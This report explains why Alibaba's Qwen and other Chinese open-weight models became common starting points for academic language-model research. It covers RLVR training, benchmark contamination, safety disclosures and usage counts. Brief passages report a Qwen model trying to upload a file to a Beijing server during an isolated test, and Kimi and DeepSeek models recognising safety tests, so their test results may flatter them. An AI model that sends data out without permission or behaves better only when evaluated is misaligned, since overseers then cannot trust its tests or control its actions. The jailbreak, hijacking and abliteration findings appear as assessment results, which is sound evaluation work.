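# Qwen, Kimi and GLM as default models for academic AI research

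## Open-weight models and how studies are built on them

An open-weight language model is one whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download. Researchers can run such a model on their university's own machines, inspect its workings and train it further. Without the weights, they can usually do little more than send prompts to a company's service and study the replies. Since 2024, academics who study how language models learn and how they go wrong have increasingly started from open-weight models made in China, especially Alibaba's Qwen. Many of their results therefore come from a single model family, meaning the models that one developer trains from related data and recipes, and it is unclear how far those results apply to language models in general.

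Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, has released Qwen models since 2023. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up founded that year, makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, an older Beijing company that uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. In June 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which some users found to be the first open-weight model reliable enough for daily programming (Shen, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*). In July, Moonshot presented Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the world's largest open-weight system (The Straits Times, 2026, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*). Alibaba still publishes the weights of smaller models but not those of its newest flagship (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

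Those smaller models matter most to universities. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes at the same precision. Few academic groups can run a model of that size, let alone train it.

Access to a model's weights determines which experiments researchers can run. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights, and over 130 that used closed ones. The studies of closed models relied almost entirely on prompting. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals mostly required the weights, because few companies offer such access to closed models, and those that do restrict it heavily. Nearly 90% of the open-model papers had an academic author, although CSET notes that academics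 are more likely to publish.

### Choosing a starting model

In a typical study of this kind, researchers train a model with a few billion parameters on mathematics questions, test it before and after, and report the difference. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with ten models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, and their run on Qwen2.5-7B is a clear example.

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, showed that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could by itself get a model with 671 billion parameters to produce long chains of reasoning. Academic groups wanted to know if the same would happen in models they could afford, and most of them tried it on Qwen2.5. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) lists four such attempts and uses nearly the same materials itself: a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the harder questions from a public mathematics dataset.

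A study's starting model is the checkpoint, or saved copy of a model's parameters, from which the study begins its own training. Zeng and colleagues started from a base model, a checkpoint that has only been through pretraining. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Qwen2.5's pretraining text contained 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2025).

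Developers often end pretraining with mid-training, a stage on selected, task-heavy data such as mathematics and instructions, which can change a base model a great deal. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the company behind DeepSeek-R1, tests such a stage, though not under that name. After 400 billion tokens of general text, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 2.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 3.2% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. After a further 150 billion tokens of mathematical text, with no reinforcement learning, it scored 19.1% on GSM8K and 14.4% on MATH.

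Alibaba's Qwen team says it pretrains in stages so that it can change the mixture of text along the way. For Qwen2.5, it added the training data from its specialised mathematics and programming models, along with synthetic text on mathematics, code and general knowledge written by earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models. The Qwen2.5 base models were therefore trained partly on the output of instruction-tuned models. Zeng and colleagues think this explains why the base models could follow instructions and often checked their own work before any reinforcement learning.

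An instruct model is a checkpoint that the developer has trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. All training after pretraining is called post-training. Qwen2.5's post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, on more than a million examples, followed by two rounds of reinforcement learning. Alibaba published base and instruct versions in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and released five of those sizes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

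Starting from a base or an instruct model can change the result of an otherwise identical experiment. Zeng and colleagues trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with reinforcement learning, both with and without general supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The trained model averaged 49.6% over six mathematics benchmarks without the fine-tuning, but only 34.0% when it first had 4,000 steps of it.

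### Training with a reward that a program can check

The study by Zeng and colleagues uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Older reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like an answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, replaced that network with a function that verifies the answer. In Zeng and colleagues' study, a program compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward does not depend on the reasoning that leads to the answer.

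The training questions for Qwen2.5-7B were roughly 8,000 problems from the upper three of MATH's five difficulty levels. In each round the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 questions. An algorithm then had to turn the ones and zeros into changes in the parameters. Zeng and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath*. It scores each answer against the other answers to the same question, and the score is the answer's advantage:

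advantage = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers to one question receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean reward is 0.5 and the differences from it are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each difference squared is 0.25, so the average of the squares is also 0.25, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.5. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The training step then makes every token of the first and fourth answers more probable and every token of the second and third less probable.

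This calculation averages the squares over the whole group, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Some software divides by one less than the group size instead, which would give +0.87 and −0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and the variety of rewards in the group.

The variety of rewards matters more. If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (software adds a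 tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero) and the question has no effect on the model. This is probably part of the reason that training fails when the questions are too hard for the starting model, as Zeng and colleagues also found.

GRPO became popular with small laboratories partly because it needs less computing power. The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs an additional network, about the same size as the model being trained, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Both algorithms also limit how much the model can change in one update. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the objective stops increasing once a token's probability has moved 20% in the favoured direction, and a small penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

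Researchers on tighter budgets often save memory with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists mostly of large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix and learns a correction to it, stored as the product of two thin matrices. Full fine-tuning of a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix adjusts 16 million numbers. A rank-16 correction uses a 4,000 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,000 matrix, which together contain 128,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The correction can express only a limited kind of change, but that is enough for many tasks, and LoRA lets researchers fine-tune fairly large models on one or two graphics cards.

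### Scoring the result

Zeng and colleagues scored the model on six benchmarks before and after training. Three of them come up throughout the literature on Qwen.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School-level word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic | 88.2% | 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems held out from MATH, a collection of competition questions | 64.6% | 78.2% |
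| AIME 2024 | 30 problems from a selective American high-school contest, each with a whole number as its answer | 3.3% | 20.0% |

The headline result is the 13.6-point gain on MATH-500, or 68 more problems solved out of 500. The more dramatic gain on AIME is an increase from one correct answer before training to six after. A single run on so few problems is noisy, so Zeng and colleagues also averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. That average rose from 0.3% to 15.6%.

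### How a gain can come from the starting model

The natural interpretation of these numbers, that RLVR taught the model to reason better, assumes that the test questions were new to it. Zeng and colleagues took the usual precaution of setting aside the 500 test problems and another 500 for validation, and drew their training questions only from the rest of MATH and from GSM8K's training set. This kept the test problems out of their own stage of training, but MATH had been public since 2021, so the 18 trillion tokens used earlier to pretrain Qwen2.5 may have included them.

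Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark questions or answers. It is one kind of confound, which here means a property of the starting model that produces a result wrongly credited to the method under study. This is a concern with Qwen because researchers have found signs that its mathematics models memorized part of MATH-500.

When a study reports the difference between scores before and after training, contamination cancels out only if the model relies on memorized answers equally often both times. Suppose the pretraining data contained 150 of the 500 test problems with their answers, and the starting model reproduces the memorized answer half the time. The rest of the time, it wanders off, stops too late or puts the answer where the scoring program doesn't find it. Suppose reinforcement learning on entirely different questions then corrects these faults, so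 that the model reproduces the memorized answer every time. The score rises by 75 problems, or 15 points, though the model is no better at mathematics. These numbers are invented, but the gain is about as large as the real one, and a benchmark score alone doesn't show whether a gain comes from recall or from better mathematics.

None of this shows that the gain Zeng and colleagues reported came from memory. Their recipe also raised the scores of models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, which is some evidence that the method works. But before-and-after comparisons on a single model cannot settle the question, however many there are. If a dozen groups all start from Qwen2.5-7B, they inherit the same pretraining data, and a flaw in that data would push their results in the same direction.

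Like contamination, a base model's existing habits can confound a study. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B already had a strong habit of checking its own work before RLVR, and that the habit changed little during training. Someone who looked at the model only after training might conclude that the reward had taught it this habit.

The direct way to look for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions, which requires more than open weights. The Qwen team released the parameters of Qwen2.5 but describes its 18 trillion training tokens only in outline, saying which kinds of text it filtered out, which it increased, and which earlier models wrote the synthetic part. Even if outsiders had the files, synthetic text would complicate the search, because a model can rewrite a test question in words that an exact match would miss.

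An open-data model is an open-weight model whose training data are also public. The best-known example is OLMo, from the American non-profit institute Ai2. Researchers can search its training data for a given test question, whereas with Qwen they have had to test what the finished model can reproduce. It also helps when a study controls more than the last stage of training. *SPT* (2026) put a model with only 360 million parameters through mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and then RLVR, compared it with a version that skipped mid-training, and promised to release the checkpoints from every stage.

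## What Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu released and what they said about safety

Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu publish weights but not training data, so outsiders learn how the companies built their models mostly from their technical reports, launch posts and model cards (the descriptive pages that accompany a download). A common view is that the companies released these models with little safety framing, meaning that they reported few safety tests, described few risks and didn't present open weights as a help to safety research. That is fairly accurate for 2024 and 2025, but less so for Alibaba's newest flagship, whose weights Alibaba has not released.

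### Open models and a closed flagship

| Qwen release | Date | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | Seven sizes, 0.5 to 72 billion | Open |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Eight sizes, 0.6 to 235 billion | Open |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1 trillion | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | Open |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Open |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Closed |
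| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 35 billion | Open |

A label such as 35B-A3B marks a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 3 billion of 35 billion. That makes it quick to run, but the hardware still has to hold all 35 billion, which take up about 70 gigabytes.

Alibaba published a base checkpoint for every Qwen2.5 size. For Qwen3, it published base checkpoints for the sizes up to 14 billion parameters and for the 30-billion mixture-of-experts model, but not for the 32-billion and 235-billion models.

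Qwen's licences have become more permissive. Alibaba's table lists the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model under a research licence and the 72-billion-parameter one under a separate licence, but *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes both as limited to research. The Qwen3 README puts all the team's open-weight models under Apache 2.0. Qwen4-35B-A3B has the same licence, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

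Moonshot and Zhipu have released fewer and much larger models. In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, with 1 trillion parameters, and Zhipu released GLM-4.5, with 355 billion. Both companies included base checkpoints and used the permissive MIT licence, which Moonshot modified slightly. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 online on 27 July, as The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters* notes. By November, Alibaba was comparing its new model with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1.

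Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to resources. Moonshot and Zhipu have less computing power and concentrate on a single flagship, while Alibaba has a large cloud business and can maintain models in a range of sizes. A university group can prompt Kimi or GLM, or rent hardware to study their internals, but it can afford to train only Qwen.

Before Qwen4-Max, Alibaba had released the weights of only one Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, although Stan's article on the November launch contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships" as if all of them had been open. Qwen3-Max had closed weights, like the Max models before it, according to *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Qwen3.7-Max was closed too, and the same publisher's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* adds that top-tier Qwen models had been closed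 since late 2025. The open version of Qwen3.8-Max handles only text, while Alibaba's hosted version also takes images, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

The press statement is partly true if "flagship" means the best model that Alibaba chose to open in a generation. Alibaba called Qwen2.5-72B its open-weight flagship, but it also sold two closed models, Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus, through its cloud service. So Alibaba's policy of opening its best model lasted about three months, from August to November 2026.

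The closing of Qwen4-Max changes little for most academic groups because the model, like Kimi K3, is too large for them to train. They can still use Qwen3.8-Max if they want a very large Qwen model to examine or to generate training examples.

Alibaba used its open Qwen2 models to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining text and to write part of it, and outsiders can still download and study those models. (One of the filters, a general reward model, was already proprietary.) If Alibaba uses Qwen4-Max the same way for smaller Qwen4 models, they may inherit traits from a model that nobody outside the company can inspect. Alibaba did not say in its launch post whether it will do this. Park (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports only that Alibaba promised smaller open models from the same lineage, trained with the same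 generation of techniques.

Park also looked for the amount of data used to train Qwen4-Max and couldn't find it. Alibaba published a graph of the model's error falling during pretraining, but the horizontal axis shows the percentage completed, not the number of tokens. The company had published the total number of tokens for Qwen2.5.

Alibaba will probably keep releasing the weights of its small models, as it did while keeping Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max closed. On 17 November Park found no Qwen4 weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but less than three weeks later TechNode reported the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B. At 35 billion parameters, that model is too big for groups that train on one graphics card, so they will have to stay with earlier generations until Alibaba releases something smaller.

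### What the companies wrote about safety

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* mentions safety in a three-sentence bullet point on the last round of reinforcement learning. A reward model judged answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and "debiasing", and the team writes that the training kept the model's answers safe and readable. The report's labelling criteria later briefly define harmlessness as putting the user's safety first and avoiding anything that might encourage illegal, immoral or harmful acts.

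The team describes at much greater length how it filtered and balanced the pretraining data. It reduced the share of e-commerce, social media and entertainment and raised the share of technology, science and academic research. The account does not cover dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons.

The README for Qwen3 has no passage on safety. It uses "alignment" to mean how well the models match users' preferences in creative writing, role-play and conversation. Because a README is mainly a guide to running the software, the omission is weak evidence about what Alibaba tested and better evidence of what it thought new users needed to know.

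Alibaba's main safety product in 2025 was Qwen3Guard, a separate model that labels users' prompts and models' answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. McGuinness's *Qwen Goes to the Max* describes it as the team's first attempt at a guardrail. According to BestHub's *Inside Qwen’s Midnight Release*, Alibaba trained it on 1.19 million labelled examples, built it for 119 languages and dialects, and released versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One variant checks each token as another model generates it, so an application can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

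Qwen3Guard is some evidence that Alibaba did not ignore safety, because it took real work to build and Alibaba released its weights openly. But it protects only the applications that install it, so someone who downloads Qwen3-8B for an experiment gets the model without the guard.

Zhipu published little about safety with GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares Zhipu's results with those of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Zhipu made claims about coding but reported no results on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking, or refusal of harmful requests. For the earlier GLM-5, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds flaws in real open-source software. The index gives no details of any biological or chemical evaluation of GLM-5 and mentions none for Alibaba's Qwen3.5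 Max.

The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety disclosures on 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those 31 had the result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The other 13 presumably had a general statement without a result.

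These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The companies may have run tests that they didn't publish. Counting releases also gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models, which probably matters for a company like Alibaba that puts out dozens of versions at a time. China Economic Review gives no matching figure for Western developers, so readers can't tell from the 3.6% how unusual the Chinese companies are.

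Alibaba wrote much more about safety when it released Qwen4-Max. It said it had kept training data on defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but removed data that would make a model better at attacks. It also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Stan links these changes to outside scrutiny. In October the AI company Cohere said an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment.

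Alibaba also gave Reuters two results, which Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) repeats. Qwen4-Max scored 14.7% on a test of writing secure code, up from 8% for the previous model. Alibaba's internal evaluations found no evidence that Qwen4-Max would significantly increase people's ability to carry out dangerous tasks. Reuters did not verify either result. The secure-code score is still low, and the second result is hard to judge without knowing what the tests were. Academics can send prompts to Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's service, but they can't examine how safety training changed the model's internals.

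### Why the companies released weights

Alibaba's stated reasons for releasing open-weight models are access and growth. The Qwen2.5 report says such models let more people take part in research, encourage collaboration and speed up the development of applications, but it doesn't single out safety research. When Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max, Zhang (2026) described the aim as lower costs and fewer barriers for developers and users in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, a report in the state-run Global Times.

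Meinhardt and colleagues found similar motives across Chinese laboratories, where researchers see open releases as a way to earn credibility abroad and keep a community of developers building on their work. Competition adds pressure to release models openly. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

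Zhang also quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who argues that American restrictions on chips pushed Chinese companies towards efficient models that customers can run themselves. Ma says open models create ecosystems, which bring longer-lasting advantages than selling access to closed models as products. Ma also says that China's open releases offer a collaborative approach to AI safety and governance. But Ma is an outside commentator, and the remark is about how countries should deal with one another, not about letting researchers experiment on models.

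Safety researchers have therefore benefited greatly from models released for other purposes. When a Chinese developer, DeepSeek, did link safety to open weights in December 2026, it did so to limit their release. TechNode reported that the company had set safety conditions for publishing the weights of its most capable model.

### What outside assessors found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven independent experts graded each company in each area against absolute standards, and the Institute averaged their grades.

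Zhipu scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87 on a scale where an A is 4.0, so both received a D-. Zhipu had received a D six months earlier. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+ (2.66). The three companies that failed were American (xAI), Chinese (DeepSeek) and French (Mistral), so nationality alone doesn't explain the ranking. The Institute did not grade Moonshot.

Both companies got an F for risk assessment and an F for their plans to control highly advanced AI. Neither had published a safety framework, a document setting out which risks a company will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. The experts gave them a little credit for signing voluntary commitments and for having safety teams. They thought the grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative, and they called leaving the gravest risks to the government "complete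 passivity".

The experts judged Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave, and noted that both the Qwen team and Alibaba's security department work on safety. They called Zhipu more transparent than other Chinese companies. "Little safety framing" therefore describes the launch documents more accurately than it describes the companies' work as a whole.

These grades depend heavily on documentation, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would get a low grade. The Institute relies on public material and a voluntary questionnaire, which Zhipu answered and Alibaba did not, and it says it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

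CAISI examined a model instead of a company. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it tested what a university would download and not Zhipu's hosted service. It found GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its findings on safety were mixed:

- CAISI put 30 openly malicious hacking requests to the model, and it refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.
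- On ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software step by step, without an openly malicious framing, it never refused.
- It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.
- None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model will read.

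CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with extra safeguards around the model such as separate classifiers that detect dangerous subjects, but it ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights. Part of the difference on biology may therefore come from those safeguards and not from how Zhipu trained the model.

People who host a model themselves can also remove its refusals, for example by abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. Refusal tests are also of limited use to researchers who start from a base checkpoint, because developers teach most refusals in post-training.

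Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software benchmark that CAISI wrote itself. A private benchmark is much less likely than a public one to have leaked into a model's training data.

Kimi and Qwen appear together in tests by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports the share of safe answers and the share of jailbreak attempts that each model resisted:

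| Model | Safe answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 94% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from the Qwen team | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 81% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 | Over 99% | 100% |

One of the two Qwen models resisted jailbreaks far more often than the other, although they have the same number of parameters. A safety result for one Qwen checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to another, which matters to researchers who choose a checkpoint for its size or mathematics score. MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, matched Claude on both measures.

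In July 2025 CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, published evaluations of 15 models, including nine Qwen and four GLM models. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, which leaves two outside those categories. It also reports that CAICT anonymised most of the results, so readers can't tell which ratings belong to Qwen.

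Outside safety tests can also overstate how safely a model behaves in ordinary use, if the model recognises the tests and behaves better during them. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found both Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro able to recognise such tests.

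## How much research uses these models

Nobody keeps a register of which studies start from which model, so people estimate how far academics have moved to Qwen by counting downloads, papers and derivatives (models that others made by further training a released one). Papers are the most direct measure because they are what academics produce, but they are also the hardest to count accurately, and most published counts are rough.

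### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open-weight language models released since ChatGPT. It extends figures that Lambert first gathered for the ATOM Project, a campaign he runs for stronger American open models. Hugging Face gave the two researchers monthly download figures for the leading developers up to July 2025, and they removed abnormal spikes. Since then, their own program has recorded every model's running download total on the site each day.

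| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative downloads, September 2025 | 325.4 million | 323.7 million |
| Cumulative downloads, March 2026 | 942.1 million | 476.0 million |
| Share of new derivatives, earlier | 1% (January 2024) | 44% (August 2024, its peak) |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 69% | 11% |

Qwen passed Llama in downloads in September 2025 and had almost twice as many six months later. Lambert and Brand stopped removing spikes from the data in August 2025, so the data is noisiest for the months in which Qwen gained 617 million downloads and Llama gained 152 million. The change applies to both families and probably doesn't alter their order, but it may exaggerate the gap.

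Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files. Automated software tests can inflate the count because they often run many times a day and may fetch the same small model each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose automated tests download OPT-125M, a tiny model that few people use. Downloads can also understate use, since a laboratory may fetch a model once, copy it to a shared disk and run a hundred experiments on it.

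Automated traffic inflates download figures most for small models, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge, and about three quarters of the downloads they track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Those downloads could come from academic work, since universities can afford to train models of that size, or from automated tests, since small models take the fewest resources to load.

Lambert and Brand also list the ten most downloaded models in each size class as of 23 May 2026. Between 1 and 5 billion parameters, the listed Qwen models have 681 million downloads and the listed Llama models have 163 million. Between 7 and 9 billion, a popular size for academic experiments, Qwen has 292 million and Llama has 268 million, and the most downloaded model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen's lead in downloads therefore comes largely from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters.

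A stricter count of downloads changes the ranking. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records, which include at most one download per user per model per day. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads and ignored downloads of any model more than a year old, because they think outdated software accounts for much of that traffic. By this count, DeepSeek's account had 9.6% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and Qwen's had 4.6%.

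The download count doesn't mean that researchers preferred DeepSeek, because it includes image and speech models and credits each download to whoever uploaded the file. Converted copies of Qwen that other people post therefore don't count for Alibaba. One such copy, of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reached the top ten by itself.

### Derivatives

A derivative is better evidence of research than a download because someone had to train it and chose to publish it. Lambert and Brand find derivatives through a tag in which the uploader names the parent model. They count only derivatives that have more than five downloads and whose parent is on their list. They exclude copies that only convert a model to run on a home computer.

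*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the most of any model family on Hugging Face. This total counts a hobbyist's role-play model the same as a checkpoint that took a university group three months. It also misses a lot of research, because many groups never upload their checkpoints, and studies that examine a model's internals without training it produce no derivatives.

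The 69% share is for February 2026 alone, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share from May 2025 onwards as 40% or more and growing slowly. That is probably a better guide to the usual level. Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10%.

It is also hard to say when Qwen took the lead. Lambert and Brand write that it became the most popular parent model as early as June 2024, but they attribute that month's jump mostly to spam that got through their filter. Llama then had its best months for derivatives in the second half of 2024. Qwen began its steady rise with the release of Qwen2.5 that September.

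Research on RLVR (reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers) depends on Qwen even more than the overall share suggests. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares nine baselines, all checkpoints that earlier groups trained with RLVR and released. Eight started from Qwen models, and the ninth is the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Zeng and colleagues trained in the study described earlier.

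Three of those eight appear under DeepSeek's name because they were built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on answers from R1. A count by developer name would miss that they are based on Qwen. The nine baselines are one team's selection, not a survey of the field, but anyone comparing a new RLVR method with published ones will mostly be comparing it with Qwen models.

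### Papers

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama was the most used model in a sample of 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), the CSET study cited in the first section, also shows that little of the most-cited work involved Qwen at that time. For each of eight model families, the study reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral each had more than 100 such papers, while the original Qwen and Qwen1.5 had 46 between them. Of the 258 reviewed papers that used a model in a way that required its weights, 17 were in the Qwen group. Because of the cap of 100, these numbers can't be converted into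 market shares. The sample also has no separate entry for Qwen2.5, the generation that most of the later training experiments used.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) has the best count for 2026. Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million scientific papers in all fields for the names of 98 model families. Names like "Gemini" and "Falcon" have other meanings, and authors discuss many models they never use, so Dunivin trained small language models to judge from the surrounding passage whether a name referred to the language model and whether the authors had used it. Another small model removed statements disclosing that a chatbot helped write the paper. About 340,000 papers contained a possible model name, and about 167,000 remained after these checks.

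The counts for January to June 2026 are below. The last column combines the two groups of papers.

| Family | Papers that used only this family | Papers that used it with others | Share of all papers that used a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3,544 (22.0%) | 18,011 (62.1%) | 48% |
| Llama | 1,382 (8.6%) | 11,963 (41.3%) | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 482 (3.0%) | 7,599 (26.2%) | 18% |
| Kimi | 19 (0.1%) | 1,382 (4.8%) | 3% |

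OpenAI's GPT family is still ahead of Qwen in both groups, with 44.2% of the papers that used a single family and 64.6% of the rest. Qwen leads clearly among open-weight models, and half of the papers that used only one family, an open-weight one, used Qwen.

The classifier used to identify which model families a paper's authors had used was right about 89% of the time. It was trained on labels from DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which Dunivin checked against 150 hand-labelled passages. Errors of that size could shift a family's share by a few points, but they are unlikely to explain Qwen's 13-point lead over Llama among single-family papers.

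Dunivin's definition of use is a more serious limitation for judging which models researchers start their training from. It includes training the model, but also prompting it, testing it or having it label data. The 48% therefore includes many papers that only ran Qwen on a benchmark alongside several other models. Papers that used a single model family are better evidence of a deliberate choice, although Dunivin thinks many of them are applied work rather than research on language models. No published count separates out academic studies that started their own training from Qwen.

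### Why Llama still leads in mentions

By contrast, Keenable's *Llama remains research’s dominant open model* (2026), a report that software compiled without human review, puts Llama ahead of Qwen. It is based on the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between December 2022 and August 2026. In the last, incomplete quarter, 1.92% of the papers mentioned Llama and 1.30% mentioned Qwen.

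Searching titles and abstracts is a poor way to find out which models researchers started from. Authors usually name a model there when their claim is about it, but a group that tests a new training method on Qwen2.5-7B may name the model only in the methods section. This seems to be common. Keenable has 5,649 mentions of Llama over almost four years, whereas Dunivin found 13,345 papers that used Llama in the first half of 2026. Dunivin's collection is broader, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

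Llama also has a larger role than Qwen as a point of comparison. In Dunivin's data for 2026, almost nine papers used Llama alongside other model families for every one that used it alone, compared with about five for Qwen. Authors who want to show that a method works on more than one model may well name both Llama and Qwen in the abstract, even if they did most of the work on Qwen.

The word "Llama" also appears in the names of software other than Meta's models, such as LLaMA-Factory, a program for fine-tuning Qwen and other models. A search for the word may count papers about such tools as papers about Meta's models.

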